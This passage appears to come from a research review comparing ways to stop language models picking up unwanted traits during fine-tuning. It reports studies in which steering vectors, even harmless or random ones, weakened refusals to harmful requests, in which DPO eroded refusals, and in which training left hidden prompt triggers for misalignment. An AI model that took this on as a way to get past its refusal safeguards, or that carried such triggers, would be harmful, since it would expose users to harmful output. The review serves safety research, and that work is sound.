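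The audit's main weakness is that each point comes from a single training run, with no confidence interval. The HarmBench percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 159, so Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% appears to be from 13 prompts to 19. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval is roughly ±7 points around a difference of less than 4, so the rise could easily be chance. An odd result in the hallucination runs could easily be chance too. Llama's attack success fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%. The large falls, of 39 to 85 points, are well beyond this kind of noise and occurred in all three models.

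The audit also doesn't show whether the models became safer in a useful way. It used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so a model that had also begun to refuse harmless requests would have scored just as well. It also can't show whether preventative steering has fewer side effects than steering a finished model. Tang and colleagues steered the original models for comparison, but they measured only the trait and coherence. Steering them pushed both traits below 6% and usually kept coherence above 89%, although coherence fell to 40% when Llama was steered against hallucination at full strength. The original models showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time before steering, compared with 89% to 100% after fine-tuning, so the two methods were not tested on the same task.

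### Steering for harmless purposes

Steering a finished model can weaken its refusals even when the developer means no harm and uses only harmless data. Xiong and colleagues tested two steering vectors of this kind on two Llama models and a Gemma model, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. One was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, and the other to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. The JSON vector was computed from the difference between activations on the same queries with and without an instruction to use JSON.

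The first vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma and by a few percentage points in the Llama models, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 points. But the models also complied with more of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, which the researchers submitted without any disguise. The first vector raised Llama 3's compliance from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

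The first result is unsurprising, since the researchers built that vector by contrasting compliance with refusal. The JSON result is more worrying because the vector was unrelated to safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors act by changing the opening of the response. Steering changed the predictions most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins an apology or starts to answer. A response that opens with a JSON bracket has skipped the usual refusal, and the model tends to continue the way it started.

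In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that even random directions raised harmful compliance, from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In their main test, they applied 1,000 random directions to a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests. The model complied 4.6% of the time, at an intervention strength that lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their judge counted garbled answers as safe, so those answers did not add to this figure.

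Steering with 1,000 SAE features gave 4.6% compliance, the same rate as random directions. Of these features, 817 led the model to comply with at least one of the 100 requests, but none worked on more than 35 requests, and success on one kind of request was a poor predictor of success on another. A developer therefore can't show that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests.

### Overlap with refusal

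Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from overlap with a refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed such a direction as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With adversarial wording, it rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait.

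In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and r explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects. Vectors that pointed away from r, such as the one for sycophancy, made the models easier to attack, and vectors that pointed along it made them harder to attack. The relationship was steeper in larger Qwen models. A difference of 0.1 in the cosine corresponded to about 13 points of attack success per unit of steering strength in the model with 7 billion weights, and about 19 points in the one with 32 billion. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion weights, the cosine did not predict the effects.

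The same overlap affected responses to harmless requests. A vector that pointed along r sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models, while one that pointed away from r reduced them. So some of the vectors that seemed to improve safety were just making the model refuse more.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the SAE features that weakened refusals had cosines near zero with the refusal direction. The two kinds of intervention may weaken refusals in different ways. A trait vector can overlap substantially with r, while a random direction in thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with any given direction and probably weakens refusals by disrupting the computation in later layers. In their main test, Korznikov and colleagues also used large disturbances, at 50% to 75% of the average length of an activation.

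Removing the overlap from the steering vector only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues projected r out of each vector before adding it to the activations, but this typically reduced the effect on attack success by only 15% to 25%. They suggest the effect may persist because refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves the others, or because later layers restore the removed component.

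*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports more success with a direction found by optimisation. The optimisation searches for the part of a steering vector that weakens safety, under the constraints that steering must keep its intended effect and false refusals must stay within a limit. Removing the single direction it found substantially reduced the damage, including under types of attack that the search had not used. This suggests that the difference of means may have been the wrong direction to remove.

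Xiong and colleagues had some early success when they included harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector. They also advise developers to treat a steering vector as a change to the product and to repeat the safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

Another option is to steer only when necessary. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening a refusal feature made a model more robust to attacks but worse at general tasks. Strengthening an unrelated philosophy feature also lowered performance, so the loss was not specific to safety steering. The study proposes leaving the model unsteered on safe prompts, which need no extra push towards refusal. This requires a detector that can identify safe prompts.

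### Forecasting side effects from a feature's statistics

Testing every candidate feature on many benchmarks takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance which features are likely to cause trouble. In June 2026, Duan tried to predict this for 300 SAE features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to activations on Wikipedia text and measured two things:

- **Stability** is how consistently the feature changes the output. It is the average absolute cosine between the change in one context and the mean change over all contexts.
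- **Collateral spread** is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

Duan then fitted a linear regression to statistics available without steering, including how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours', how often other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction directly affects the output scores. The formula for the change in feature j gives a reason to expect this to work, because a direction in a crowded region is more likely to have a large product with many of the gradients gⱼ.

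The predictions were moderately accurate. For the number of later features affected, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama, and in every model the regression was more accurate than predictions from a feature's frequency or typical activation alone. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while the direct effect on the output scores was the best predictor of collateral spread in Pythia and Llama.

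In a more practical test, Duan used the regression to pick one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that should not, then steered with both on new text.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean | Collateral spread, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
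| Gemma 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The chosen features were better on both measures only in GPT-2. In Pythia they were more stable, and in Llama they had less collateral spread. The difference in Gemma was tiny. When Duan switched to an SAE with four times as many features for the same Llama model, the chosen features were more stable but no longer had less collateral spread. A developer would therefore have to measure some features and fit a new regression for each model and SAE.

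The groups contained only 25 to 32 features. Collateral spread counts changes inside the model, which may not affect its behaviour. A feature with a low count could still weaken refusals if one of the few features it disturbs matters for refusal. The forecasts are most useful for deciding which features to test first. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes a similar use, flagging features in crowded regions that respond even to weak steering, since these may activate their neighbours.

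### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

If crowded features cause side effects, a developer could try to train features that are less crowded. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this in February 2026 by adding a penalty to the loss of an SAE:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum over all pairs of (fⱼ·fₖ)²

Here fⱼ and fₖ are the directions of two features. The penalty is zero only when every pair is at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. The penalty can still reduce the dot products.

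Miller and colleagues also derived a limit on the interference. In an idealised linear model, they compare the output after changing one feature by δ with the output that would result if the change affected nothing else. With d features of length 1, the average squared difference is at most

½ × A² × (d − 1) × μ × (Kσ² + δ²)

where μ is the average squared dot product between two features, K is the number active at once, σ² is the variance of their values, and A measures how strongly features can affect the output. Halving μ halves the limit. Doubling δ quadruples the part that comes from the intervention, which is another reason to use the weakest steering that works. Real models are not linear, so the formula gives no guarantee for them.

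To apply the penalty, the researchers fine-tuned an existing SAE with 65,536 features and froze its directions. They inserted it in the middle of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, so that everything passing to later layers went through it. They also trained a LoRA adapter on mathematics problems to let the model adjust.

They tested the result by swapping features for first names while the model solved word problems, using 3,960 combinations of 12 names and 30 problems. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy at mathematics did not differ significantly. In one case they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer.

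The rest of the text changed slightly less with the strongest penalty than with none, as hoped, but the two weaker penalties made it change more. The test was also easy, because the name of the person in a word problem does not affect the answer. Traits such as sycophancy and refusal are probably harder to separate, since both affect whether a model goes along with a request. Miller and colleagues did not measure refusals. Their method also requires retraining the model around the SAE, so it cannot reduce the side effects of a steering vector for a model that is already in use.

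## Comparing interventions on the same training run

Most studies so far have tested one method, each on its own choice of behaviour, model and data. A 63% reduction in one study and a 90% reduction in another therefore don't show which method is better. Two studies from June 2026 allow a fairer comparison because each tested several methods on the same training data. Bhalla and colleagues compared data filtering, inoculation prompting, steering during training and reward shaping in DPO. Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation, a KL penalty and their own inoculation adapters in supervised fine-tuning.

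### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues began with traits they had planted in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and refusing to take sides. For each trait, they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses to show it and added 13,680 preference pairs in which only the chosen response showed it. Each change affected about 5% of the data. They then tried to prevent the trait during DPO.

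The researchers filtered individual words that scored highly along the trait's steering vector, rather than whole examples, because deleting the planted pairs would simply restore the ordinary dataset. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping reduced the traits substantially in most cases. Token filtering was less reliable for traits spread over a whole response. Deleting the word "goblin" removes most of the habit of mentioning goblins, but deleting formal words from an answer leaves its formal sentence structure in place.

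On whole responses, the vectors separated each trait from neutral text with an F1 score between 0.96 and 1.00 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), so poor detection does not explain why token filtering was weak. A vector can detect formality in a response even if no particular word makes it formal.

This was an easy test for the other methods. Models from the GPT-4.1 family wrote both the planted responses and the examples used to compute the vectors, and also judged the results. The vectors therefore probably matched the planted traits more closely than they would match a habit that arose by accident.

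### Five formatting habits

The next test used habits that the same model picks up from the unmodified Dolci preference data: bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Each training run targeted one habit, and a text search counted all five in the model's answers. The researchers expressed the result as a recovery:

recovery = (rate after plain DPO − rate after corrected DPO) / (rate after plain DPO − rate after SFT)

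If 20% of answers contained bold type after SFT, 60% after plain DPO and 30% after corrected DPO, the correction would have removed 30 of the 40 percentage points that plain DPO added, a recovery of 75%. A recovery above 100% means that the correction moved the rate past its SFT level.

Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, usually with little loss of accuracy. Token filtering probably did better here than on the planted traits because a bold marker or an emoji occupies specific tokens. Both methods depended heavily on the detector. On single tokens, for example, a linear probe for tables had an F1 score of 0.60, while an attention probe, which can also use the preceding tokens, scored close to 1.

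This ranking favours blunt methods, however, because it measures how far each habit fell when training targeted the other habits. Bhalla and colleagues measured targeted and untargeted habits separately and found that every method strongly affected the untargeted ones. The linear probes reacted to formatting in general, although the researchers had trained each one to distinguish its habit from one of the others.

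SAE features were more selective but less powerful. An SAE tends to split formatting into narrow features, which helps keep tables separate from emoji. It may also split bold type into one feature for Markdown and another for LaTeX, and the researchers used only one feature per habit. Combining all the features for bold type might strengthen the effect, but they did not test this. A probe that reacts to every kind of formatting may be good enough for a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but it would be a poor choice for one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables.

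### Lost refusals

DPO on public preference data had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried three methods to prevent this in four models, using a refusal vector computed from each model before DPO. The first, filtering, scored how strongly each response refused and dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest relative to the chosen one. The second, reward shaping, used the same scores to correct the loss. The third steered the model during training.

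In each cell below, the first figure is the average rate of harmful responses across several safety tests, and the second is the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The figures for the three corrections come from the best setting the researchers found.

| Model | After SFT | Plain DPO | Steering on chosen responses | Filtering pairs | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 5.9% / 82.0% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
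| OLMo 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 9.4% / 91.6% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 11.6% / 99.6% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Llama 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 17.9% / 98.4% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

The researchers conclude that only reward shaping worked fairly consistently. It produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. Filtering can only remove pairs that teach compliance. Reward shaping also gives more weight to pairs that teach refusal, so it can make a model much safer than it was before DPO. Every corrected model kept at least 70% of the accuracy that DPO had added.

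Reward shaping improved safety, but the share of harmless requests the models answered was 4 to 18 percentage points lower than with plain DPO. In three of the four models, this share also fell below its level after SFT. A smaller λ would probably have reduced it less, since the table shows settings that did well on safety.

Filtering looks better in these figures than the researchers' conclusion suggests. In all four models, it reduced harmful responses to the SFT level or below, and the models answered more harmless requests and scored higher on accuracy than they had after SFT. Filtering seems at least as good as reward shaping for a developer who only wants to undo the damage from DPO. Reward shaping is more useful to a developer who wants stronger refusals than the model had before and can accept some unnecessary ones.

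Steering worked well in the smallest Llama model but hardly at all in the largest. Part of the difference may come from uneven tuning. The researchers tried 12 combinations of steering settings on each of the two smaller models, but only one on OLMo 32B and two on Llama 70B. They also tried inoculation prompting but left it out of the results because it gave no consistent improvement, and often none at all.

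### How steering weakened the refusal vector

The steering method in the table was the reverse of preventative steering and was meant to strengthen refusals. While the model processed chosen responses that refused, the researchers pushed its activations away from refusal, so that the weights would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse.

To find out why the steering method worked poorly, Bhalla and colleagues measured dose-response curves by steering each trained model along the original refusal vector at a range of strengths and counting refusals on 200 prompts. In models trained with this method, the vector had lost some of its effect, mainly when the researchers subtracted it to produce compliance.

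That pattern makes sense because training had rewarded the model for refusing despite a vector that pushed it towards compliance. A model can do this either by refusing more strongly or by becoming less sensitive to the vector. In the second case, much of the apparent learning is only resistance to the vector.

The refusal direction might also have rotated, which would make the old vector out of date. The researchers therefore computed a new vector from each trained model and repeated the test. The new vector reduced the problem but did not remove it, so rotation explains only part of it. After filtering or reward shaping, both the old and new vectors still worked. This matters to a developer who plans to steer or monitor refusals later, because training could damage the direction they would rely on.

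Steering on the rejected responses worked better than steering on the chosen ones. The model learns harmful behaviour from pairs in which the rejected response refuses a harmful request. If the vector accounts for the low ranking of that refusal, training changes the weights less to produce it. In Llama 70B, steering on the rejected responses reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for steering on the chosen responses, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. The refusal vector also remained more usable. Reward shaping changes the loss without adding a vector to the activations, so the model can't learn to counteract one.

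### Four behaviours tied to particular prompts

The audit of Dolci had also found behaviours that appear only with certain kinds of prompt. After DPO, the model invented links on sensitive topics, praised nonsensical physics questions and was better at recognising which benchmark a description referred to. It was also more inclined than before DPO to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. In the preference data, a refusal was often the rejected response.

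For each behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering, reward shaping or both, and used 100 test prompts. The last column of the table uses the same recovery formula as the formatting test.

| Behaviour | After SFT | Plain DPO | Best correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 (filtering) | 15% |
| Praise for physics questions, rated 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) | 44% |
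| Fan fiction, rated 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (filtering) | 7% |
| Benchmarks recognised | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) | 12% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented almost ten times as many as before DPO. Praise for physics questions moved a larger share of the way back to its level before DPO, but 100 ratings were too few to rule out chance. Goodfire acknowledges that neither problem is solved and expects developers will need other methods, such as rewriting the data.

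The researchers suggest that these behaviours are hard to isolate because each combines several concepts. Fan fiction about fish overlaps with other creative writing, so deleting the offending 0.1% to 0.3% of pairs leaves many related examples. They also found a much larger group of such stories in the SFT data, so the model had already learned the genre. General encouragement to write fiction may have been enough to make the model produce it.

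Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. To prevent invented links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs (3.75% of the dataset) in which a search had found links in the chosen response, but the number of invented links fell by only 14%. Rosser and Lee similarly found that stripping bold markers from SFT data did not reduce the use of bold type. In both cases, the model seems to have learned the habit from something other than direct examples. Reward shaping was even less effective against invented links, leaving between 399 and 429 at the four strengths tested.

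Reward shaping can also work on a narrow part of the data when the examples clearly show the trait. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a poetic tone only on about 6,400 pairs whose chosen response was creative writing. The model's creative writing improved, its answers to other prompts hardly changed, and its average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of plain DPO's. When they rewarded playfulness on every pair, accuracy fell by 10.7 points at a strength of 32. Limiting a correction to the relevant examples can therefore greatly reduce the loss of accuracy.

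### Why a comparison needs two scores

A method can prevent unwanted learning simply by preventing all learning. For example, setting the learning rate to zero would prevent emergent misalignment, but it would also stop the model from learning its task. Riché and colleagues therefore trained models on examples that each showed a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous advice, and measured both traits after training.

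Many studies try to teach a model a narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, while preventing it from spreading to other subjects. A method that stops anything from spreading would do well in such a test, although developers usually want useful lessons to spread. These experiments avoided that bias by also requiring the wanted trait to appear on new subjects.

To put different traits on a common scale, the researchers used two reference models. One learned from clean data that showed only the wanted trait, and the other learned from the mixed data without any correction:

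W = (wanted trait with the method − original model) / (clean training − original model)

U = (unwanted trait with the method − original model) / (uncorrected training − original model)

They limited both values to between 0 and 1 and used W − U to pick the best version of a method. Suppose the original model never answers in French and never gives misaligned answers. Clean training raises French answers to 90%, and uncorrected training raises misaligned answers to 40%. A method that leaves French answers at 72% and misaligned answers at 10% has W = 0.8 and U = 0.25, for a score of 0.55. A method that prevents all learning scores 0 − 0 = 0. Uncorrected training also scores about zero, because it teaches both traits in full.

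### The nine setups

The nine setups used models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one, a Llama model was to learn to cite academic sources from answers that also contained harmful medical advice. In another, a Qwen model was to learn to promote products from dangerous advice about extreme sports. The unwanted traits in the other setups included poetic style, flattery and hate speech. On average, the methods ranked as follows:

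- **Inoculation adapters** gave the best trade-offs. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much as preventative steering and suppressed more. The complementary-gated version kept about as much as uncorrected training and suppressed about as much as preventative steering.
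- **Inoculation prompting and preventative steering** were the best of the older methods.
- **Concept ablation** did worse than these two.
- **The KL penalty** did worst, even though the researchers picked the best of three strengths for each setup.

The ranking is uncertain because results varied widely between setups. Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals around the averages are too wide for firm conclusions beyond these nine cases. For misalignment, the intervals within each setup are also somewhat too narrow, because the researchers treated ten answers to each of 48 questions as 480 independent results.

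Three of the nine setups used traits chosen because prompts could not elicit them, which favoured the adapters by lowering the average for inoculation prompting. But in the four setups with emergent misalignment, the design favoured inoculation prompting and preventative steering, because the researchers reported the best of three versions of each. They trained only one basic adapter per setup.

The KL penalty did poorly in the comparison by Riché and colleagues, but Kaczér and colleagues found that such a penalty removed at least 90% of broad misalignment. The results probably differ because the models were supposed to learn different things. Riché and colleagues computed the penalty on everyday requests. A model that has learned to answer everything in French will answer those requests in French too, so the penalty discourages the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Kaczér and colleagues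 measured whether a narrow behaviour spread, so it helped that the penalty discouraged change in general.

### Traits that prompts cannot elicit, and unexpected triggers

Inoculation prompting did poorly on the French cipher, the hate speech and the base model's flattery, and the problem also arose outside these specially chosen cases. In the emergent misalignment setups, the first prompts Riché and colleagues tried often failed to make the original model misbehave, perhaps because its safety training led it to refuse. They then generated ten rewordings and kept the most effective, which asked the model to play a wicked adviser.

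Inoculation prompting also left many of the hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues had described. Some were prompts that a business might really use, such as one telling the model that it works for an adventure sports retailer. To separate a new trigger from a prompt that would have affected the original model anyway, the researchers define

trigger strength = (trait with the test prompt − trait with a neutral prompt) in the trained model − the same difference in the original model

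If the retailer prompt raised misalignment from 2% to 12% in the trained model and from 1% to 3% in the original, the trigger strength would be 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

Inoculation prompting produced triggers in the three setups that the researchers selected for this test and in a fourth with harmful financial advice. It did not clearly produce them in a fifth setup with poetic style. None of the methods, including the adapters, stopped models from showing the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it directly. Even models trained on clean data showed it when asked, to some extent, so fine-tuning itself may weaken refusals.

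### The results side by side

Every method in the table requires the developer to repeat a training stage. "Steering towards the unwanted trait" includes preventative steering, and "steering against the wanted trait" is the method that weakened the refusal vector.

| Intervention | Best case | Failure | Extra cost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole pairs | Restored refusals in all four models | Fan fiction and benchmark recognition | Scoring the dataset once; some lost data | DPO |
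| Filtering tokens | Formatting habits | Traits spread over a whole response | A detector that works on single words | DPO |
| Reward shaping | Fewest harmful responses in all four models | Invented links; more refusals of harmless requests | Scoring the dataset once; tuning λ | DPO |
| Inoculation prompting | Planted traits that a prompt can elicit | Lost refusals, traits that prompts cannot elicit, hidden triggers | Writing and testing prompts | SFT or DPO |
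| Steering towards the unwanted trait | Planted traits, the cipher and hate speech | The base model's flattery | Example responses for the vector; tuning the strength | SFT or DPO |
| Steering against the wanted trait | Refusals in Llama 8B | Refusals in Llama 70B; a weaker refusal vector | The same | DPO |
| Concept ablation | Slightly better than prompting on traits that prompts cannot elicit | Weaker on average than prompting or preventative steering | Finding and interpreting directions | SFT |
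| KL penalty | Keeping a narrow behaviour narrow, in Kaczér and colleagues' tests | Worst average when the wanted trait should spread | Running the original model on neutral text | SFT |
| Inoculation adapters | Traits that prompts cannot elicit | Some loss of the wanted trait; triggers with the gated versions | Usually about 5,000 examples and another adapter to train | SFT |

### Where the studies disagree

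The clearest disagreement is over inoculation prompting. It was one of the best older methods in Riché and colleagues' tests, but it failed to protect refusals in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. The choice of behaviour may explain much of the difference. Both groups had some success with planted traits that a model readily shows on request. In the refusal test, the prompt had to elicit compliance with harmful requests, which a safety-trained model resists even when asked. The hate speech experiment failed for the same reason.

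DPO may add another difficulty. In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt helps if it makes the training response more likely. DPO depends on the gap between two responses. Let A(y) be the amount by which the inoculation prompt raises the log-probability of response y in the starting model. If only the model in training sees the prompt, DPO starts with a margin of

β × ( A(chosen) − A(rejected) )

instead of zero. A prompt that makes both responses ten times as likely leaves the margin at zero, so it does nothing to reduce the initial pressure to learn the trait. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this cancellation with the planted traits by showing the prompt only with the chosen response. Because they left the refusal runs out of their results, it is unclear whether cancellation contributed to the failure there.

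The two groups mostly used steering during training in opposite ways, which may be why their findings seem to disagree. Preventative steering did fairly well for Riché and colleagues because it supplied the unwanted trait. The version that failed for Bhalla and colleagues made the wanted trait harder to produce, and their results improved when they used the vector to account for the unwanted lesson instead.

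Other results cannot be compared across the papers. Riché and colleagues could not usefully filter their data because every example contained both traits, so removing those with the bad trait would have left nothing to train on. They did not test reward shaping, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test inoculation adapters, so it remains unknown which of these two methods works better.

Both groups also had a stake in the outcome. Bhalla and colleagues work with Goodfire, which is building these data tools into a commercial product. Riché and colleagues invented the adapters that performed best, although three of the four authors had also co-written one of the original papers on inoculation prompting. Both studies report failures of their own methods, which makes selective reporting less worrying, but an independent group might tune the competing methods differently.

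Neither study tested a frontier model, and the largest models they used had 70 billion parameters. None of the comparisons involved RL, where an inoculation prompt can also make the unwanted behaviour more frequent.
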